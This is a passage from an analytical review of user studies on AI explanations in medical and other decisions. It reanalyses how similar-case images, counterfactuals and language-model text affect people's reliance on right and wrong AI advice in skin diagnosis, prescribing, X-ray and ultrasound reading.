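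People accept some mentions of a different outcome. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on a simulated drink-driving app. Some explanations were causal, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Others were counterfactual, such as that he would have been under the limit with three. Counterfactual explanations led to more trust and satisfaction than causal ones, but did not help people predict the app's later decisions more accurately. Counterfactual explanations and opposing cases both describe the other side of the limit, but a counterfactual states the one fact that matters, while users have to work it out from an opposing case. A counterfactual also assumes that the app is right about John, so users have no reason to doubt the answer because of it.

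*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) measured what people do when they have a decision to make, which none of these ratings shows. In the study, 45 volunteers chose insulin doses as if they had type 1 diabetes. One group saw the system's advice alone, another saw it with a rule, and a third saw it with two past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been correct. After a practice round with feedback, participants made 30 decisions, and the advice was right two-thirds of the time. Those who saw the two situations followed the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Participants' ratings of how well they could tell when the advice was correct did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made (r = 0.146).

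Showing a supporting case together with an opposing one made people follow advice more often in one experiment and lowered their trust in another. The results are compatible because van der Waa and colleagues compared the pair with no explanation, while Gates and colleagues compared it with a single supporting case. The choice of opposing case may also matter. In an example from van der Waa and colleagues, the temperature is 8 degrees and the system advises a lower dose of insulin. The supporting case is from a day at 7 degrees, and the opposing case, in which a normal dose was correct, is from a day at 31. An opposing case so different from the present one makes the advice look safer. If a normal dose had been correct at 9 degrees, the user would have had a reason to hesitate.

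## Skin diagnosis with similar images or written explanations

Xu and colleagues tested how similar images affect people's decisions and compared the images with text from a language model. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians named the condition in each photograph from a much wider range of possibilities. A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

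The study came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The published abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, gives the same numbers of lay people and physicians as the preprint. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu cites a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% for language-model text, and both match the preprint. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint.

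### What the lay participants saw

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs from a pool with equal numbers of melanomas and moles. An image classifier supplied a diagnosis for each one, and the researchers selected the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two, close to its usual accuracy. Participants first learned a checklist of warning signs, such as an irregular border, and practised on two examples. Each then saw one of four displays:

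- **Answer alone:** the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it.
- **Heat map:** colours over the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the diagnosis.
- **Similar images:** three photographs from the training data with the same label as the diagnosis.
- **Language-model text:** a short list of reasons for the diagnosis.

The similar images came from same-answer retrieval, so a melanoma that the classifier mistook for a mole appeared with three moles. The written explanations were just as one-sided, because the researchers gave the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and told it to explain that diagnosis. When the classifier mistook an abnormal mole for a melanoma, the written explanation included the fact that the two halves of the mark did not match. A layperson would have had little reason to doubt that explanation.

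Human-first groups judged each photograph before seeing the AI's advice, while AI-first groups saw the advice from the start and judged the photograph again after the advice disappeared. Only the human-first groups gave an unaided answer, so the changes in accuracy below must come from them. If the groups were of equal size, each display had about 78 human-first users, who saw about 156 wrong diagnoses in total.

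### Lay people's gains and losses

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% after they saw the AI's advice. The increase was 4.8 percentage points with the answer alone, 5.5 with heat maps, 6.3 with similar images and 7.7 with written explanations. Anyone who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored 83.3%.

Nearly all of the improvement came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore helped people avoid false alarms but did little to help them spot cancers. Average accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although dismissing a melanoma may do a person far more harm than worrying about a mole.

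The results also depended on whether the AI was right:

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | 62.9% | −6.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 61.7% | −5.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 60.9% | −6.1 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61.2% | −7.7 |

The first two columns are Xu and colleagues' results, in percentage points, and the last two follow from them. The break-even accuracy is how often the AI must be right for its advice to leave people no better or worse off. If the AI is right with probability p, then:

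change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

This equals zero when p = loss / (gain + loss). For similar images, that is 17.0 / (10.9 + 17.0), or about 61%. As a check, setting p to the experiment's AI accuracy of 83.3% gives a gain of 6.25 points, close to the 6.3 that Xu and colleagues report.

The break-even accuracy is almost the same for all four displays. Explanations made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, in roughly equal proportion. This suggests the explanations mainly led people to follow the AI more often and did little to help them recognise its errors.

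The last column supports this reading. There are only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy on photographs the AI got wrong means an equal rise in agreement with its wrong answers. With similar images, agreement with right answers rose by 10.9 points and agreement with wrong answers by 17.0, so the gap between them narrowed by 6.1 points, compared with 6.0 for the answer alone. By this measure, similar images did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and text may have made them slightly worse at it.

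Even so, similar images raised average accuracy more than the answer alone did, because this AI was usually right. Compared with the answer alone, they raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.4 points when it was wrong. On these figures, similar images give higher average accuracy than the answer alone whenever the AI is right more than about 51% of the time. For written explanations, that threshold is about 58%.

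These calculations assume that the gains and losses would stay the same if the AI's accuracy changed. In practice, people might follow a weaker model less, and its mistakes might be more obvious.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, as saying that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. The table supports this, but people's first answers were already right about 70% of the time, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. If that rate held for both kinds of photograph, right advice could correct at most 30 answers in 100, while wrong advice could spoil up to 70.

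Someone who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, breaks even when the AI is as accurate as they are unaided, which is 69.7% here. The actual break-even figures are 7 to 9 points lower, so people may have followed right advice somewhat more readily than wrong advice. But the photographs the classifier got wrong may also have been harder for people. In that case, people would have had fewer right answers to lose by following wrong advice, which would lower the break-even point even if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

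### Which differences are reliable

All four displays raised lay people's overall accuracy significantly, and right advice had a significantly better effect than wrong advice (p < 0.001 in each case). The differences between displays are much less certain. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice on accuracy was 23.2 points with the answer alone and 34.5 points with text, a significant difference of 11.3 points (p = 0.032). The gap with similar images differed from the gap with the answer alone by 4.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.367).

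Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between text and any other display when they looked at the gains and losses separately. They write that text reduced accuracy significantly more than the answer alone when the AI was wrong, but the test they cite measures the gap between right and wrong advice. Comparing the losses directly gave p = 0.108 for text against the answer alone and p = 0.389 for text against similar images.

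The evidence is therefore fairly good that written explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Similar images may have had a weaker version of this effect, but the experiment was too small to establish it. If the users of each display saw about 156 wrong diagnoses in total, the 2.4-point difference in losses between similar images and the answer alone amounts to about four decisions.

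### Similar images or text

Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public might use similar images, because these "encourage active comparison rather than passive acceptance". They argue that comparing photographs takes effort, while text gives users a ready-made account of how what they see fits the diagnosis. This could well explain why text had the larger effects. But similar images did not improve discrimination over the answer alone, as they should have if comparing photographs had helped people catch errors.

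Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, which allows a rough test of whether lay people noticed when the similar images were a poor match. When the diagnosis was wrong, the estimated loss was about 7 points larger with low-rated images than with high-rated ones. It should have been smaller if people had noticed the poor matches. The estimate is very uncertain, and an image can be uninformative without being a poor match, but there is no sign here that people were checking the images successfully.

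Lay people did not seem to notice poor written explanations either. When the AI was right but the explanation was low-rated, they gained about 9 points more with written explanations than with similar images. The preprint reports p = 0.011 for this difference in its main text and 0.041 in a supplementary table. When the AI was wrong, people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other three displays combined.

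The prompt may have made the text more persuasive. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to be as brief as possible and to list only the signs it was certain of, and they acknowledge that this may have produced a confident tone. GPT-4V is also an old model now. No group saw text that mentioned the signs against a diagnosis, or a display that put the nearest melanoma beside the nearest mole. Either might have had a different effect.

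The task resembles triage because suspecting melanoma is a reason to see a doctor soon. But participants saw a photograph without the patient's age or history. None of them saw past cases beside a language model's own answer, because the classifier made every diagnosis and GPT-4V only wrote reasons for it.

### Physicians naming a diagnosis

The physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Ten photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a temporary rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma, and the other two showed conditions from a list of 30 others. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

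Before seeing any advice, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and had it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. Physicians rarely have to diagnose from a photograph alone. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment, in which the figures for primary care physicians were 14% and 19%.

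With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 21.5 points for the first diagnosis and by 43.5 points for all three together. The gains by display, after adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, were:

| Display | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Language-model text | 17.7 | 36.9 |

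Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. That is true of their first diagnoses, but they did best with heat maps when all three diagnoses counted. The differences in first diagnoses could be due to chance. Clinicians scored 4.9 points lower with similar images than with the prediction alone (p = 0.472), and 8.1 points lower with written explanations.

Other skin cancer studies give mixed evidence on whether it is best to show the AI's answer alone. *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) also found that an AI's probabilities for each diagnosis helped more than similar images. But in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were slightly more accurate with explanations (82.7%) than with predictions alone (79.9%).

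One apparent benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence followed their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, confidence again followed accuracy more closely with written explanations than with the other displays combined. The preprint gives no separate correlation for similar images. These figures describe physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, not their trust in the AI.

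### Whether physicians resisted the AI's errors

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display, including similar images. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors, and they call the physicians "resilient" in the published abstract.

However, physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Before the advice, they were right on 11.5% of photographs, while lay people were right on about 70%, so wrong advice could lower lay people's accuracy much more. If the groups were of equal size, about 19 physicians used each display in the human-first order, and together they saw about 48 wrong diagnoses. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with the right answer on only five or six of those. Even if they had abandoned half of these answers, their accuracy would have fallen by only about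 6 points, which would be hard to detect in such a small group.

Accuracy also fails to measure most of the ways a physician could follow a wrong AI diagnosis. Suppose a photograph shows pityriasis rosea, a physician first writes "psoriasis", and the AI wrongly says "Lyme disease". If the physician switches to Lyme disease, the AI has determined the final diagnosis, but accuracy has not changed because both answers are wrong. Switching from one wrong answer to another is impossible with only two options. A physician can also add the AI's wrong diagnosis in second or third place without lowering the accuracy of their first choice.

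A more informative measure would be how often the AI's wrong diagnosis appeared in the physician's final answer. Groh and colleagues built an interface that records this directly. After seeing the AI's suggestion, physicians pressed a button to put it first in their list of diagnoses, add it to the list or leave the list unchanged.

The physicians may simply have been reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first. The diagnosis they finally ranked first was correct about 33% of the time, while the AI was correct about 79% of the time, so they ranked the AI's diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where it was correct. Physicians who rarely follow correct advice may also rarely follow wrong advice, even if they are not good at telling the two apart.

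*Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts, and the physicians' results here are too insensitive to be strong evidence against that. Still, none of this shows that physicians are easily misled. They know much more than lay people about what the signs in a photograph mean, and that knowledge probably helps them reject at least some bad suggestions.

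### Deferring or simply being wrong

Xu and colleagues also classified participants as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. Lay people saw two wrong AI diagnoses each, so anyone who got both of those photographs wrong counted as deferential.

This definition does not separate people who followed the AI from people who would have been wrong anyway. A lay participant who ignores the AI and is right 69.7% of the time would miss both photographs about 9% of the time (0.303 × 0.303), so the measure would rarely mislabel this person as deferential. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would miss both of two such photographs 78% of the time, and all of three 69% of the time. Most physicians who ignored the AI would therefore count as deferential.

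The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group's initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but less skilled people are also more likely to misjudge the photographs that the AI got wrong, so the definition of deference would produce some of this difference by itself.

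Medical students were 6.7 points more likely than physicians to count as deferential (p = 0.037). Both groups did the same task, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap. But physicians would be less likely to count as deferential if they recognised more of the conditions, even if both groups gave the AI's advice equal weight.

The evidence that lay people deferred does not depend on this classification. In the human-first groups, their accuracy fell after they saw a wrong diagnosis, so more of them must have switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For physicians and students, the same before-and-after answers could be used to calculate a better measure, relative self-reliance, which is how often they kept a right diagnosis after wrong advice.

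Participants also rated their trust in the AI at the end, on statements such as "I can trust AI system". Lay people who gave higher ratings were more likely to count as deferential, but physicians' ratings were not measurably associated with deference. Xu and colleagues did not compare the ratings between displays, but they controlled for them in most of the lay analyses. If an explanation worked by raising trust, this could hide part of its effect.

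### Seeing the AI's answer first

The AI-first order is closer to how people use chatbots, but the order made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay people in the human-first order finished 0.5 points higher than those in the AI-first order (p = 0.650), and physicians finished 2.0 points lower (p = 0.572).

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They base this on the share of people classed as deferential. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the advice first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with language-model text. None of these differences was significant after adjustment for participants' characteristics, and the classification has the faults described above. For similar images, the adjusted increase was 9.8 points among lay people (p = 0.067) and 9.0 among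 physicians (p = 0.412).

According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups". The published abstract states only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The published wording fits the data better. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first as "noticeably more likely to defer to it", which is a stronger claim than either the data or the published abstract supports.

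People in the AI-first groups looked at the photograph again after the AI's advice disappeared, but this did not measurably help them correct the diagnoses they had made with it. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among physicians, and neither change was significant.

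## Physicians shown examples when prescribing and reading scans

Three experiments showed examples beside a model's answer in clinical tasks other than skin diagnosis: screening cancer prescriptions, reading chest X-rays and judging fetal age from ultrasound scans.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied 41 medical practitioners. Naiseh (2021), in *C-XAI*, a doctoral thesis, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 41 were UK doctors and pharmacists who check whether a prescription suits the patient's condition and history. Each judged ten invented patients with the help of a mock-up that recommended confirming or rejecting the prescription. Half of the recommendations were wrong. There were five displays, and each practitioner saw every display once with a right recommendation and once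 with a wrong one:

- **No explanation.**
- **Local:** how much each fact about this patient contributed to the recommendation.
- **Global:** how much each kind of fact counts in the model's decisions generally.
- **Counterfactual:** a change that would reverse the recommendation, such as a platelet count of at least 75 instead of 60.
- **Example-based:** an earlier patient with a similar history, given as the reason for the recommendation.

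The earlier patient supported the recommendation, as in same-answer retrieval. Naiseh wrote the scenarios with a cancer specialist and used no working model or search program, so the experiment cannot show how convincing a real search's matches would be.

The chest X-ray experiment took place in 2022 with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight X-rays with a simulated tool that was wrong on two. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the tool's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the condition the tool had named, even when the tool was wrong, with a note that the tool had found the two images similar. The example came with a diagnosis but no patient history or outcome. Nobody saw the tool's answer alone, so the results show how examples compare with boxes but not whether examples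 are better than no explanation.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate how far pregnancies had progressed (gestational age) from 65 images of fetal heads. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation, with at least a day between stages. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was unfamiliar. The clinicians' unaided estimates were off by 23.5 days on average, and the model's by 9.4 days.

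The ultrasound model reached its answer by comparing parts of the new scan with parts of example scans from its training data, then weighting the similarities to choose an age range of about two weeks. The display marked the matching parts with boxes and heat maps. On average, four examples accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning. Nicolson and colleagues let each example count towards several age ranges, so some examples could come from fetuses much older or younger than the estimate. That may be why one clinician could not understand examples from "completely different" gestations.

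### Clearer but not more trusted

After each decision in the prescription experiment, participants used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate three statements about whether they understood the system, whether they could rely on it and whether it was competent. The table gives the average ratings, how often participants followed the recommendation and how often they decided correctly.

| Display | Understandable | Reliable | Competent | Followed | Correct |
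|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.99 | 2.65 | 2.89 | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| Example-based | 3.38 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Counterfactual | 3.65 | 2.95 | 3.46 | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Local | 2.36 | 2.89 | 3.00 | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Global | 2.15 | 2.54 | 2.81 | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Examples made the system much easier to understand, but participants rated its competence the same as with no explanation. Reliability ratings did not differ significantly between any of the displays. In interviews, one participant said that examples resembled what clinicians do but were "not a proper explanation", and wanted to see what connected this patient's condition to the recommendation. The same participant asked how a machine defines similarity. Another wanted to choose which facts the system used to find similar patients.

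Examples did not raise trust in the ultrasound experiment either. When the explanations appeared, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was significant with only ten people. The clinicians became more confident in their own estimates, but only from 3.33 to 3.39 (p = 0.014), and they were judging scans for the third time. Those who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling confidence ratings and more high and low ones. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were using the examples to calibrate their confidence. If so, their more confident estimates should also be more accurate, but the confidence ratings alone cannot show whether they were.

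Reviews of other kinds of explanation are no more consistent. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five and had no effect in three. In the other two, both by Naiseh and co-workers, the effect depended on the explanation. The count is a weak guide because the studies measured different things, with one using radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust. Another study had only two physicians.

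### Following right and wrong advice

Naiseh concludes that explanations made practitioners follow the AI more but did not help them recognise its errors. The last two columns of the table allow a closer look. Half of the recommendations were wrong and participants could only accept or reject them, so:

share of right advice accepted = followed + correct − 50%

share of wrong advice accepted = followed − correct + 50%

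Without an explanation, practitioners accepted about 60% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. With an example, they accepted about 90% and 46%. The gap between the two rates therefore rose from about 20 points to 44, so practitioners became considerably better at telling right advice from wrong. They improved because they accepted more of the right advice. Naiseh is correct that they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and the number of wrong recommendations they accepted did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.231). In the skin experiment, similar images had no such benefit for lay people.

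This is the most favourable result for examples among the three experiments, but it needs some caution. Each display appeared with only 41 right and 41 wrong recommendations, and the estimates may be off by a decision or two. The other three explanations did about as well, so the benefit may have come from giving any reason for the recommendation. Showing one group an irrelevant patient would have tested this, but no group saw one. The invented explanations may also have fitted the right recommendations better than a real system's would.

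Clinicians may not have examined the explanations closely. In a separate part of the thesis, 16 doctors and pharmacists thought aloud while making similar decisions. They used the explanation properly in 46% of 160 decisions, and skipped or misapplied it in the rest. One pharmacist looked for examples like those "already experienced in the past", which Naiseh classifies as seeking confirmation.

Examples did less well in the chest X-ray experiment, where the comparison was with boxes:

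| | Example image | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the tool was right | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| Correct diagnoses when the tool was wrong | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| Correct diagnoses overall | 70.7% | 75.7% |
| Average time on right advice | 22.7 seconds | 19.0 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 23.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

The difference was well beyond chance when the tool was right, but not when it was wrong (p = 0.39). Physicians who saw example images would have been right about 75% of the time if they had accepted every diagnosis the tool gave. They scored lower because they lost more correct diagnoses by departing from the tool's advice when it was right than they gained by catching its errors. At these rates, example images would lead to more correct diagnoses than boxes only if the tool were right less than about a quarter of the time.

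Boxes may have helped more than example images because they show where the abnormality is on the patient's own X-ray, while an example image shows only what it looks like in someone else. The largest gaps were for a broken rib, which 46% of physicians diagnosed correctly with an example image and 64% with boxes, and for a hiatus hernia, where the figures were 80% and 97%. For a pneumonia in the upper right lung, which physicians rarely missed, they did about equally well with either display.

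The tool also stated a confidence between 65% and 94%. When the tool was right, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with examples only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes particularly persuaded the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were particularly sceptical of low-confidence examples. However, high confidence also came with tighter boxes and more textbook-like example images, so the number itself may not have caused the difference. The researchers chose the numbers at random, so a higher number did not mean the diagnosis was more likely to be right.

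### Slower acceptance

The X-ray researchers also measured "simple trust", which they describe as reliance without verification, by how quickly physicians came to agree or disagree with the tool. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the tool was right or wrong. Physicians' ratings of the tool's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ measurably between the two displays, so ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

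Physicians shown examples were right on 62 of the 238 X-rays where the tool's advice was wrong (26%), compared with 45 of 191 (24%) for physicians shown boxes. Those with examples spent about four seconds longer on the advice, and if that time had gone into effective checking, they should have caught clearly more of the tool's errors. Comparing two X-rays takes longer than glancing at a box, whether or not the comparison helps. Because the score divides agreement by time, a display that takes longer to read lowers it even if the physician accepts the same answers.

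### Differences between clinicians

An age estimate is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues could not simply count right and wrong advice. They measured how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (new estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A clinician who first says 20 weeks, sees a model estimate of 24 and changes to 23 has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not significant.

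They also classed reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved closer to the model when it was more accurate than the clinician's unaided estimate, or did not move closer when it was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them (p = 0.3). The model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, and in the final stage they relied on it too little about twice as often as they relied on it too much.

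The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Comparing each clinician with their own earlier result leads to the same conclusion. Six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6.

Some of this variation came from changes in how much clinicians followed the model. One clinician went from agreeing with it on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician said the explanations made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so they stopped looking at its predictions. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, following it more would usually reduce their error, regardless of what they learned from the examples.

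A third clinician also improved by 7.1 days, but their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. This clinician said the display showed where to look. Examples may therefore have helped some people read the scan itself, apart from any effect on how much they relied on the model, although another round of practice could also have produced the improvement.

Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that people knew whether the explanations had helped them. In the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people had much less insight into their own performance. The correlation Nicolson and colleagues found is strong but rests on ten people, who gave their ratings only after finishing. Neither the clinicians' experience nor their earlier opinion of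 AI predicted who would benefit.

### Step-by-step text instead of a past case

A language model can also explain its answer without showing any past case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short patient history and at least one scan per case. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

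| Format | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because they varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was significant (p = 0.001), and it was significantly larger than the gain with the near-bare answer (p = 0.040). The list was about as long as the step-by-step text, so length alone does not explain the difference.

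Spitzer and colleagues argue that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was correct. That fits the comparison with the list but not the comparison with the near-bare answer, since radiologists followed wrong answers about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or the near-bare answer. Radiologists who saw the reasoning benefited partly because GPT-4 was more often right when it reasoned step by step. This format still had an advantage after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness (p = 0.016), so better answers were probably not the whole reason.

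GPT-4 also made errors on different cases depending on the format. It was wrong on five of the 20 cases with the near-bare answer, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists may have followed the list's errors because those errors were more plausible. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right, or all three wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The evidence that it is a better display is therefore much weaker than the headline gain suggests.

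Nobody in this experiment saw a past case, so we can't tell from it whether text or examples work better. In the skin experiment, physicians' gains were smallest with text, though the differences could have been due to chance. Unlike a past case, step-by-step text is about the patient in question, as were the boxes in the X-ray experiment. This is a practical advantage, because with an example the clinician still has to work out which similarities matter.

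### Whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice and concludes that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Of 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful, but in two others they lowered trust in it.

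The prescription experiment qualifies that conclusion. Even with an example, practitioners accepted nearly half of the wrong recommendations, but also nearly all of the right ones, so they were far from guessing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, lists 11 of 57 studies as showing trust that matched the AI's competence. One of the 11, whose description fits the prescription experiment, is also one of three that the review links to over-reliance or related biases. Both descriptions are fair, because people can get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and still accept many of the wrong ones.

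Jackson and colleagues' review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it does not cover the ultrasound experiment. The clinicians in that experiment had a different problem, more often ignoring a better estimate than following a worse one. The review also combines many kinds of explanation, so its totals are of little use for judging past cases in particular. For instance, it reports that local explanations worked better than global ones, but the X-ray researchers called their example images "global", while Naiseh used the word for a summary of the model's overall logic. Only three of the review's 45 studies used language models.

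More recent evidence suggests that clinicians can doubt wrong advice and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed recommendations written with a language model to 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the right ones. The study did not compare types of explanation.

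The X-ray experiment found a similar mismatch between ratings and diagnoses. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.39 points higher. Both groups had some sense of which advice was better, but when the tool was wrong, only about a quarter of the physicians' final diagnoses were correct.

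## Why similar examples expose errors in some experiments and hide them in others

In the income and profession experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar examples helped people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants made each judgment first alone and later with the AI's answer, shown with either the two most similar people in its training data or how much each fact or word had contributed to the answer. The AI was wrong on 6 of the 16 questions. When it was right, participants reached the right answer 88% of the time with either display. When it was wrong, they did so 44% of the time with examples and 21% with the other display. Their overall accuracy with examples was 71%, compared with about 61% on their own and 62.5% for the AI alone.

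Nobody in this experiment saw the AI's answer alone, so the result shows that examples worked better than contributions, but not that they reduced over-reliance compared with the answer alone. Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment included an answer-alone group, and its examples made people give up more of their correct first answers when the AI was wrong.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, also had people name birds before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Of their 136 participants, 67 saw the three most similar photographs from the training data, and the others saw a written description. A test beforehand divided participants into experts, who averaged 84%, and non-experts, who averaged 39%. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, experts who saw photographs did much worse if the photographs matched the suggested species.

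Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared examples with three other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, feature-based explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not.

| Task | People and questions | Examples shown | Result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes or professions (Chen) | 26 people; AI wrong on 6 of 16 | Two nearest, with true labels and the AI's predictions for them | Right on 44% of the AI's errors, against 21% with contributions |
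| Birds (Casolin) | 274 people in four groups; AI wrong on 5 of 12 | Two nearest, without labels | Kept 79% of right first answers against wrong advice, compared with 89% for the answer alone |
| Birds (Morrison) | 136 people, 67 with examples; AI wrong on 6 of 12 | Three nearest, without labels | Experts kept 29% of right first answers if the photographs matched the AI's answer, 57% if they did not |
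| Reoffending or forest cover (Wang and Yin) | 782 and 561 people; 32 questions each | One from the predicted class and one from another, both of which the AI had classified correctly | No improvement over explanations based on features |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the experiments compared examples with. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, a group that saw highlighted features kept 84% of their right first answers, closer to the 79% with examples. But Chen and colleagues' participants did far better with examples than with contributions when the AI was wrong, and nothing similar happened with the birds. The displays, the participants' knowledge and their first impressions could each explain the difference.

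### Whether the display could contradict the AI

Chen and colleagues' display included the AI's past mistakes, so it could give people a clear warning. The table uses their counts to show how much this mattered in the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong and participants saw examples.

| AI's record on the two examples | Right before seeing the AI | Right with the AI and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 15 of 23 (65%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
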